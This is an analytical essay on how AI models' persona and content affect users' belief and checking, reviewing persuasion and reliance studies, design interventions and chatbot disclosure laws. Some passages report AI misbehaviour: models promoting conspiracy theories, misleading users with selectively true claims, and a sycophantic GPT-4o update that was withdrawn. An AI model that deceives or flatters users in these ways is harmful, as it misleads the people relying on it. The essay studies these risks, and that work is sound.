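If an assistant persuades people mainly through content, changing its claims but not its tone should change how much it persuades them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came close to testing this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The experiments measured the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

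| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The first two versions were about equally good at spreading and correcting false beliefs, though large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy theory. Telling the model to be truthful, without mentioning friendliness or tone, made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and almost as effective as before at debunking them.

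But it did more than remove false claims. In about 15% of the conversations where the model should have promoted the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. In the rest, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. So the truth still helped, but less than the table suggests.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 could both raise and lower people's belief in the theories. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them and lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it. This difference in content had a far larger effect than any difference in manner found in persona experiments.

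Checking claims wouldn't always have protected users. Even the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations raised belief in the conspiracy by 11.5 points. A model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context, and a user who looked up each one would find it correct.

The amount of information an assistant gives matters as well as its truth, because many claims take a long time to check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with facts and evidence, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Costello and colleagues think their own models worked the same way. Each of their conversations contained about 12 specific, checkable claims relevant to the theory under discussion, and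 people had no practical way to verify them as they went along. At two minutes a claim, checking one conversation would take about 24 minutes.

The amount of information in an answer is the strongest alternative explanation to persona, but the two are hard to separate. In the two-route model, a long list of arguments can itself be a peripheral cue. A dense answer also sounds expert. If users are impressed by the number of facts alone, they are responding to something very like an authoritative manner, even though each fact counts as content. Researchers could try to separate the two by adding true but irrelevant facts to an answer and seeing whether people believe it more.

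### Differences between users

Users also range from those who check every answer to those who never check, and they sometimes differ more than personas do. In Wang (2026), *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. How credible they found the claims and replies depended mainly on their own characteristics. Ratings were higher among those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed the issue, already knew ChatGPT or were younger. Replies with a more positive tone also seemed more credible to users after Wang accounted for these differences.

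Other studies give mixed results on who is most easily swayed. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were not. Being willing to follow an argument may help people resist persuasion more than knowing a little about the subject.

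However, differences between users can't show that persona is unimportant. Everyone in Wang's study talked to ChatGPT, so the persona varied only as much as its replies did. If everyone in a town smoked twenty cigarettes a day, smoking wouldn't explain why some of them got lung cancer and others didn't, but it would still cause much of the cancer. Similarly, a persona that every user encounters could make them all check less, and a comparison between users wouldn't reveal the effect.

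### Trust built up over months

Defenders of the persona view similarly reply that most of the experiments last less than an hour, while people use the same assistant for months. A friendly, assured manner might slowly build trust that participants bring with them to the experiment, so changing the manner for half an hour would reveal little about its effect.

People in the study by Jones and colleagues may have arrived already trusting chatbots because chatbots are usually right. They followed the chatbot readily from the first question, and when their trust changed after that, it mostly fell. The one-line hints partly test this explanation, since they carried the label "The LLM Assistant says" and little else. Among people who never saw the correct answers, hints overturned 16% to 19% of confident, correct answers. That is well above the roughly 3% that the researchers expected by chance,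 but less than half the rate for conversations. So prior trust has some effect even without an argument. The effect may be larger when the hint comes from an assistant someone has used every day for a year.

Evidence on experience with AI is mixed. In Wang's study, people more familiar with ChatGPT gave higher credibility ratings, as the reply predicts, but frequent users in the conspiracy experiments were harder to persuade. In both cases, people had chosen how much to use AI. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned people to an interface and found that two weeks of AI Mode didn't noticeably change trust in AI-generated information. But two weeks is short, and AI Mode differs from ordinary search in much more than persona.

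Missing feedback may also make persona matter more. Suppose an assistant is wrong 4% of the time, but its manner has led a user to believe the rate is 2%, as firmly as if they had already seen 2 errors in 100 claims. If the user then checks n claims and finds errors in 4% of them, their new estimate is (2 + 0.04n)/(100 + n), which reaches 3% after 100 checks. At ten claims a day, that would take ten days for a user who checks every claim and more than three months for one who checks one in ten. During that time, the second user would keep checking too little because they had done too few checks to correct the impression the persona created.

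No experiment has yet tested this. A suitable experiment would have to assign people to different personas of the same model for several months, keep the claims the same, and record which sources people opened. An AI company could run it more easily than anyone else because it already controls the default personality and, as the leaked file shows, counts clicks.

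## Design changes that could make users check more

Developers can encourage users to check more without knowing how much of the problem comes from persona. They can add warnings, show how unsure the system is, link to sources, slow users down or change the assistant's tone. But checking takes time, and users spend most of it on answers that are right. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a user who checks 100 at random will check only about 5 of the wrong ones. Constant prompting can also lead people to reject true answers. A good design therefore makes people more careful with wrong answers than with right ones.

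### Warnings on every answer

In early 2026, ChatGPT displayed the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Users need almost no effort to read a notice like this, but it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

Researchers in Germany tested a stronger notice in October 2023. They showed 508 adults a chat in which a chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants also read that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. The researchers detected no effect on how trustworthy people found ChatAI or how credible they found its information. Ratings of its objectivity fell slightly, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

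Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question about whether they had read anything about ChatAI's data sources, so many probably didn't absorb the notice. Excluding them did not change the result. The experiment didn't measure whether participants checked claims, and everything in the chat was accurate, so an effective notice would have made people doubt true information.

A reminder did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 397 people. The tasks were answering logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimating the contents of jars of beans from photographs. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and then answered again. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from a participant's first answer.

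| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting made people resist bad advice, and so did leaving out the answer, but both seemed to make people resist good advice more too. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between resisting bad advice and accepting good advice. That was the one significant result in twelve such comparisons, and the reminder did not improve the balance on the bean jars, so it could be luck. The researchers had also chosen tasks whose answers people couldn't look up, so the reminder to verify, if it did anything, made people reread the argument.

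A warning could instead appear only on suspicious answers. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that sends each exchange to a second language model, by default from a different company. The second model looks for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery, and the extension highlights the words concerned. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they were more aware of the risks, and they found the flags minimally disruptive, but Elangovan and colleagues concluded that this awareness did not necessarily change what people did. Selective flags could still direct users' checking to errors, provided the second model can recognise them.

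### Showing how unsure the system is

A confidence display gives users a reason to check one answer and not another. It can show confidence for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these three levels.

| Level | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | A bar showing 20% uncertainty |
| Each argument | A diagram with the claim (20% uncertain), an argument for it (10%) and an argument against it (35%) |
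| Each word | The answer's text, with "400" shaded red |

The model supplied the percentages for the first two displays. The shading came from the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. That probability partly reflects the choice of wording, so a model that gives "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities may produce a red word in a sentence whose facts are certain.

The researchers split the 192 participants evenly among the three displays and a version with no display. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. They could open the links in an answer or search Google from the same page, and the researchers logged both.

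| | No display | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | No detectable change | 31.8% | No detectable change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No detectable change | 24.7% | No detectable change |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people check more or improved their accuracy. People checked less with the diagram. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a kind of internal verification and used it in place of outside sources. One participant didn't check because the AI had seemed to "summarize all key information".

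People who saw the diagram were, however, more likely to search when the AI was wrong. They searched for 34% of the questions it got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while the researchers detected no such difference without a display. The searches the diagram prevented may therefore have been mostly unnecessary. Even so, people who saw it accepted about 52% of the wrong answers, the same as people who saw no display. The drop in link-clicking is harder to interpret because the paper gives a rate of 32% overall but 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average 32%.

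Shading individual words raised agreement with right answers (from 83% to 89%) and with wrong ones (from 52% to 57%). Perhaps when only a few words in a paragraph are red, readers assume the rest has been checked. Some participants used the shading to decide what to verify, while others called it "visual noise".

Simpler labels have small effects. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 US adults each saw one chatbot answer about plants, physics or medication. Most of the answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones 3.62. Whether the answer was right changed the ratings by about as much as the label did, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and standing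 it in direct sunlight.

When participants learned whether the answer had been right, their trust fell more if the chatbot had seemed confident, but by then a real user might have acted on the answer. In interviews for the same paper, participants disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

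### Links that reassure people who don't open them

Source links make an answer easier to check, but they can also make it look as if somebody has already checked it. Kim and other colleagues measured both effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from Theta, the fictional model also used in the study of companion videos. Theta was again wrong half the time. Some responses came with three links, an explanation, or both. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search elsewhere.

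| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Links and explanation | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which few other designs have done. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

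The links did so without directing people to the errors. When there was no explanation, participants opened a link for about 28% of both right and wrong answers. The benefit presumably came from reading the linked pages, which were mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of people who opened a link answered correctly, compared with 24.2% of those who didn't. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). Some of the difference in accuracy may reflect who chose to click.

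Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Yet adding links to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Several participants wrote that just having sources made Theta more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no sources. An assistant that attaches links to every answer therefore also reassures users when it is wrong.

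Hedged wording might lead people to open the links more often. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), people answered quiz questions with a chatbot that sometimes began its answers with "I'm not sure". They viewed the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. This is the clearest increase in checking from any of these designs, but the study had only six participants.

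Half of the sources were irrelevant to the answer. After viewing a source, participants accepted 58% of answers when it was relevant and 16% when it was irrelevant. Rejecting an answer with an irrelevant source didn't necessarily mean catching an error, because the researchers had balanced right and wrong answers across both kinds of source. The averages are also hard to reconcile, because they imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, although they couldn't have known which was which.

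### Contradictions that users can see

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the twelve for right answers did. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. They didn't open noticeably more links or take much longer, so the contradictions seem to have improved their scrutiny without making them check more.

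A tool that highlighted contradictions would add little work and would mostly flag wrong answers, but it would have missed nine of the twelve errors here. The comparison rests on three questions, and the researchers found the contradictions in the text rather than planting them, so those questions may have differed in other ways. It still suggests that developers who train a model to write more consistent explanations, without making its answers more accurate, would remove one of the few signs of error that users can see for themselves.

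### Making people answer first, wait or ask

Designers can add friction to an assistant, making it a little harder to use so that people stop and think. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements.

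*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test with an AI adviser. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI, which was not a language model, suggested replacements and picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The results below are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

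| | No AI | Suggestion at once | With friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction reduced overreliance by a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, and the averages imply that people's accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. Participants also found the system more complex with friction, and they handled wrong suggestions best in the versions they liked and trusted least. The three kinds of friction did not differ detectably, so there's no evidence here that answering first works better than a simple delay.

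Experiments with language models suggest that having users answer before they see advice isn't enough. Everyone in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* answered first, but when bad advice on a logic question contradicted their answer, the group given plain advice failed to resist it 56% of the time. Friction can also fail in serious settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

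In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six kinds of friction into a GPT-4o chatbot. One made users draft their own response before the chatbot gave feedback and added ideas. Another blurred the reply unless users held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys. The 24 participants, who used the chatbot for short writing tasks, felt that the work was more their own with every version, but every version also increased their workload and the time they took. Chen and Gero found that friction helped when the effort went into the writing and got in the way when it went into working the interface. The study did not measure overreliance, but holding down keys would not make users more likely to notice a false claim.

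Developers could add an extra step only before the answers most likely to be wrong. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested something similar, a button that users had to click to see the model's answer and that reminded them how their expertise compared with the model's. People consulted the model less on topics with the button, and their accuracy on those topics barely changed. But their behaviour also changed on topics without the button. If the effect spreads like this, people may come to avoid the assistant on subjects where it would have helped them.

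Liao and Sundar's compulsory verification button also added friction, but it led users to evidence. That makes it a better candidate for high-stakes questions than a delay, which gives users time to think but nothing to check the answer against.

### A plainer default

The most direct change is to have the assistant answer plainly, without praise, emojis or an expert manner. This takes little time, though some people will enjoy the assistant less. Yazan and colleagues' two experiments came closest to testing this change, but gave conflicting results on whether warmth affects agreement. Neither showed that a neutral tone makes people check more.

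A company could also replace the chat with a static page for factual questions, as Anderl and colleagues suggest. The German researchers who tested the sunscreen notice compared these formats in a second experiment with 1,059 people. They attributed the same sunscreen advice to either ChatAI or a human scientist, and presented it as either a chat that unfolded on the screen or a page with headings. Readers trusted the scientist more than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7). Whichever source they saw, they found the advice less objective and less credible on the page than in the chat, even though it was accurate. In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, which included errors, the static format helped people tell good answers from bad. A static page may therefore make people doubt accurate answers as well as help them notice errors, and which effect matters more depends on how often the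 assistant is wrong.

Like a fixed warning, a plain tone that never changes doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The main advantage of a plain tone may be that it makes a change of tone easier to notice. Zhou and colleagues found that people interpret the same phrase differently depending on how certain an agent usually sounds, and users may miss "I'm not sure" when it is surrounded by compliments and emojis.

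### A tone that follows the system's confidence

An assistant could sound sure only when it is likely to be right. It would estimate the chance that its answer is correct, then choose wording to match. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one way to choose the wording. A language model receives the answer and a list of hedges that suit the estimated confidence, then adjusts the answer's tone without changing its meaning.

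Applied to the caffeine question, the scheme might produce these answers:

| Estimated confidence | Answer |
|---|---|
| 95% | Healthy adults can have up to 400 mg of caffeine a day. |
| 55% | I think healthy adults can have up to 400 mg of caffeine a day, but I could easily have the number wrong. Please check it with a food safety agency. |

The second answer tells users which part is doubtful and where to look it up. Its hedge, "I could easily have the number wrong", counts as content under the first section's rule of thumb because it can be misleading.

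The system's confidence estimate can be too low or too high. If the system is only 55% confident in the correct caffeine limit, the user wastes a few minutes checking it or rejects a true answer. If it is 95% confident in the wrong limit, it might write, "Healthy adults can have up to 600 mg of caffeine a day." A user who has learned that this assistant hedges when it is unsure then has more reason to believe the mistake than if the assistant had never hedged.

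A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the estimate. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that users check 10% of answers when the tone never varies. If the assistant hedges 100 answers, users check half of those but only 5% of the other 900, because they take plain wording as a sign that an answer is safe.

| Design | Answers checked | Wrong answers checked |
|---|---|---|
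| Same tone throughout | 100 | 5 |
| Friction that makes users check half of everything | 500 | 25 |
| Hedges on 100 answers, 40 of them wrong | 95 | 20.5 |
| Hedges on 100 answers, 5 of them wrong | 95 | 4.8 |
| Hedges on 100 answers, 2 of them wrong | 95 | 3.4 |

Users check four times as many errors as before, with slightly less effort, when the estimate is good, but they gain nothing when hedges are placed at random. The result in the last row is worse than having no scheme. A model could produce that result on subjects full of popular myths if it repeats the myths confidently and hedges about obscure facts that it has right.

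Good confidence estimates are hard to get, and asking the model for one may not help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. A system that relied on such figures would hardly ever hedge. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), training made a model's hedges a better guide to whether its answers were right. The same paper notes that people differ substantially in how much doubt they read into a given hedge, so wording that prompts one user to check with a food agency may reassure another.

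*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) found that adjusting the tone can change what people believe. This doesn't show whether users would also open more sources for the doubtful answers. The six-person pilot by Sohn and colleagues suggests they might, but its hedges were unrelated to accuracy.

A company can test the estimate before any user sees it by grading a sample of answers and comparing how often the hedged and unhedged ones are wrong. In the third row of the table, 40% of hedged answers and about 1% of unhedged ones are wrong. In the last row, 2% of hedged answers and 5% of unhedged ones are wrong, so the company would do better not to change the tone.

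## Laws and product rules on how assistants present themselves

California, the European Union and China now regulate how some chatbots present themselves. Their rules forbid chatbots from giving certain false impressions, such as that they are doctors or human beings, and some are also meant to prevent emotional dependence. None of the rules described here requires an assistant to sound unsure when it may be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have written voluntary rules about this for their own models.

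### Medical titles

A chatbot that introduces its advice with "Speaking as a cardiologist" now probably breaks the law in California. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the state's bans on false medical titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such titles in its advertising or functionality. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. The boards that license health workers enforce the law and can seek court orders. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation.

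California's governor signed AB 489 on 11 October 2025. The law sets no start date, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), lists it as non-urgent, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's usual timetable. Nevada passed a related law in 2025 that prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care.

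AB 489 covers terms, letters and phrases, so an assistant that writes "elevates serum cholesterol" without claiming a title probably complies. But people can infer a role from style alone, as they did with the scientific chatbot in the coffee experiment.

*AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says title bans exist to stop people from exploiting a trusted title. "Doctor" is informative because few people can get a medical licence, and patients would learn less from it if any chatbot could use the word. The case for the law therefore doesn't depend on whether false titles stop people from checking claims, and there is hardly any evidence on whether they do.

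### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply when this would be obvious, in the circumstances, to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has a similar test for "companion chatbots". These are systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always tell them that the chatbot isn't human. It must also repeat this at least every three hours and remind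 them to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026). Colorado, Utah and Maine have similar notice rules, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

China's measures apply to services that imitate human personality and communication and offer continuing emotional interaction. They go much further than requiring a notice. According to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. They also must not indulge users to the point of causing emotional dependence and damaging their real relationships, or use psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights. The measures took effect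 on 15 July 2026, according to the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

| | When users must learn that it is AI | Repeated reminders | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Unless it is obvious | None in the basic duty | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | Every three hours for known minors | 1 January 2026 |
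| China's measures | Always | Every two hours about time spent, and a prominent AI notice if a user seems dependent | 15 July 2026 |

Where no other Chinese law sets a penalty, authorities can order a provider to correct a violation or suspend new accounts. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. A large company would lose far more from the shutdown than from the fine.

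These laws barely apply when an adult opens a well-known assistant and asks about coffee and cholesterol. In the EU, it is presumably obvious that the assistant is AI, so no notice is required. In California, a general assistant might count as a companion chatbot, because the definition depends partly on what it is capable of, but no notice is required if nobody would be misled. China exempts question answering, work assistants and educational tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction. China's ban on manipulation comes closest to protecting users' judgement, but it wouldn't cover an office assistant that flattered people into accepting bad figures.

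California has since added protections for minors that have even less to do with whether users check an assistant's claims. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that a law signed on 10 September 2026 will limit how long minors can use chatbots and require operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

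### Whether an AI label changes what people believe

Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot can greatly change how they respond if they would otherwise assume it was a person. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) tested this in a field experiment in which a chatbot made sales calls to customers of a financial company. When the chatbot didn't disclose what it was, it sold as much as proficient human workers did. Disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by about 80%. However, the experiment measured purchases rather than doubt about factual claims, and users of an AI assistant already know they are talking to a machine.

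Gallegos and colleagues tested belief more directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by about 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no detectable effect on how far their opinions moved or how accurate they thought the message was. The study didn't compare strong and weak arguments, so it covers only half of the experiment that the second section called for.

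*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments, with 4,976 people in the US and UK, in which labels did reduce belief. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, with an effect about a third as large as that of a "false" label. It did this for both true and false headlines, whether people or AI had written them, so participants became more doubtful but no better at judging accuracy. Perhaps the label mattered more here because a headline gives readers little else to judge by, whereas a policy message contains arguments.

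None of these experiments recorded whether people looked anything up. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine also doesn't stop it from seeming human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told everyone in their first study that they would be talking to AI, and almost 68% still rated it somewhat or completely human-like.

A label tells users what kind of source they have, but they will doubt the source's claims more only if they think such sources are often wrong. The first section's formula for checking time, with the same invented values for effort and harm, shows how this could work. Suppose a user expects an unknown writer to get 4% of claims wrong and would spend 2.8 minutes checking each claim, then learns that the writer is an AI.

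| Error rate the user expects from AI | Checking time after seeing the label |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 minutes |
| 4% | 2.8 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 minutes |

The machine heuristic predicts that a user who thinks machines are especially accurate would check *less* after seeing the label. The label, like a fixed warning, also can't show users which answers to check.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

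The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks outcomes by accuracy and expressed confidence. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

When a model should hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A model then does best by sounding confident when it is more than 50% sure and by not answering when it is less sure, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead of 0, the model should hedge whenever it is between 50% and 87.5% sure. These scores are invented, but a company that trains a model to follow the ranking has to make a choice like this, which will affect how often users see "I'm not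 sure".

The same version tells models not to flatter users or agree with them by default. The facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question, so someone who suggests that elephants were the first to pass the mirror test should get the same facts as someone who asks without suggesting an answer. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging emotional reliance or isolation from other people.

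Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Whatever persona a business gives it, Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. This last rule resembles the disclosure laws, but the rules on confidence and independent thinking go well beyond them by addressing users' judgement.

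Written rules don't guarantee that an assistant will follow them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too sycophantic, although the company's Model Spec had already warned against sycophancy. Independent thinking is also hard to measure. Claude could satisfy the wording of a rule to encourage it by telling every user to check important claims, but a fixed reminder may change very little.

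### The case for alien doctors

Some critics think disclosure is too weak for medicine and want AI that nobody could confuse with a doctor. In *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs*, Milford, Herger and colleagues (2025) propose giving medical AI a physical or virtual body that looks alien, perhaps with four arms, three eyes and scaly skin, and a voice that is fluent but clearly not human.

They mainly argue that relationships between doctors and patients affect health, and that a machine made to look like a doctor would compete with those relationships but could not replace them. They also argue that human-like design repeats human prejudices. In one experiment they cite, people thought a robot with long hair was better suited to housework and care than an otherwise identical robot with short hair. They also appeal to the "uncanny valley", the idea that people warm to robots as they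 become more human-like but recoil when they are almost human.

Milford and colleagues want people to form close, trusting relationships with these alien machines, which they compare to therapy dogs, so their proposal isn't meant to make patients more sceptical. A patient who never mistakes such a machine for a doctor might still accept everything it claims. The uncanny valley is even a reason to worry less about overreliance, since people are unlikely to trust a machine too much if it repels them. Milford and colleagues present no data on trust or checking, and they concede that a vulnerable patient might see the machine as a monster.

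The closest test of their idea is an experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, which compared a symptom checker with a human-like voice to one with a flat, machine-like voice. When the AI agreed with participants, their confidence in their diagnosis rose by about a point on a seven-point scale, but when it disagreed, their confidence barely fell. This gap was almost the same for both voices, and the margin of error rules out a difference between them of much more than a third of a point. So a plainly artificial voice didn't protect people from being reassured by an AI that agreed with them, which is dangerous when both are wrong. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues conclude that designers should work on what the system says rather than how human it sounds. However, the experiment didn't test anything as obviously non-human as the proposed scaly alien with three eyes, so the proposal remains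 untested.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reject universal restrictions on human-like design and conclude that rules should depend on the culture and the use. In their research across ten countries, making a chatbot more human-like did not raise trust overall, and its effects seemed to vary by country. They all did the work at Google Research, and Google sells a chatbot, which is a reason to treat their policy advice more cautiously than their data.

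The variation between countries is a weak basis for that advice, because the researchers call those comparisons exploratory and warn against firm conclusions about any one country. Even if the differences are real, they are mainly a reason not to have a single worldwide rule. California and China already legislate for their own populations, although the EU's rule covers 27 countries, of which the second study included only Germany. Most participants wanted chatbots to be more human-like, so a uniform rule would have a drawback even where it wasn't needed. If that drawback were small, a uniform rule could make sense despite the varying effects.

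The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Milford and colleagues focus on patients, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues studied small talk about things like food and say that their results may not hold for medical or financial advice. A health service could require that its symptom checker not look like a doctor, while the law placed no restrictions on a recipe assistant called Alex. Neither study measured whether patients check what they hear, so the best reason for such a rule would be to prevent confusion about who is providing care.

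### Rules aimed at checking

Of the company rules, those on confidence have the best support from research on checking and reliance. Hedges reduced overreliance in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, and confident wording strongly affected whether players relied on Marvin in the trivia game. Rules against sycophancy also have support, because a model that agrees with users' mistakes gives them more false claims to accept. These findings don't justify a ban on friendliness or the word "I". Such a ban would have to be justified by concerns about deception or dependence instead.

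The rules on confidence would be hard to turn into law. An inspector can find "I am a nurse" with a text search, but to learn whether an assistant sounds more confident than it should, the inspector would have to grade a large sample of its answers and repeat the work after every update. A lighter option would be to make companies publish how often their assistants' confident and hedged answers are wrong. SB 243 already requires annual reports from companion chatbot operators, starting in July 2027, but these will cover suicide prevention, including how often the operator referred users to crisis services, and not error rates.
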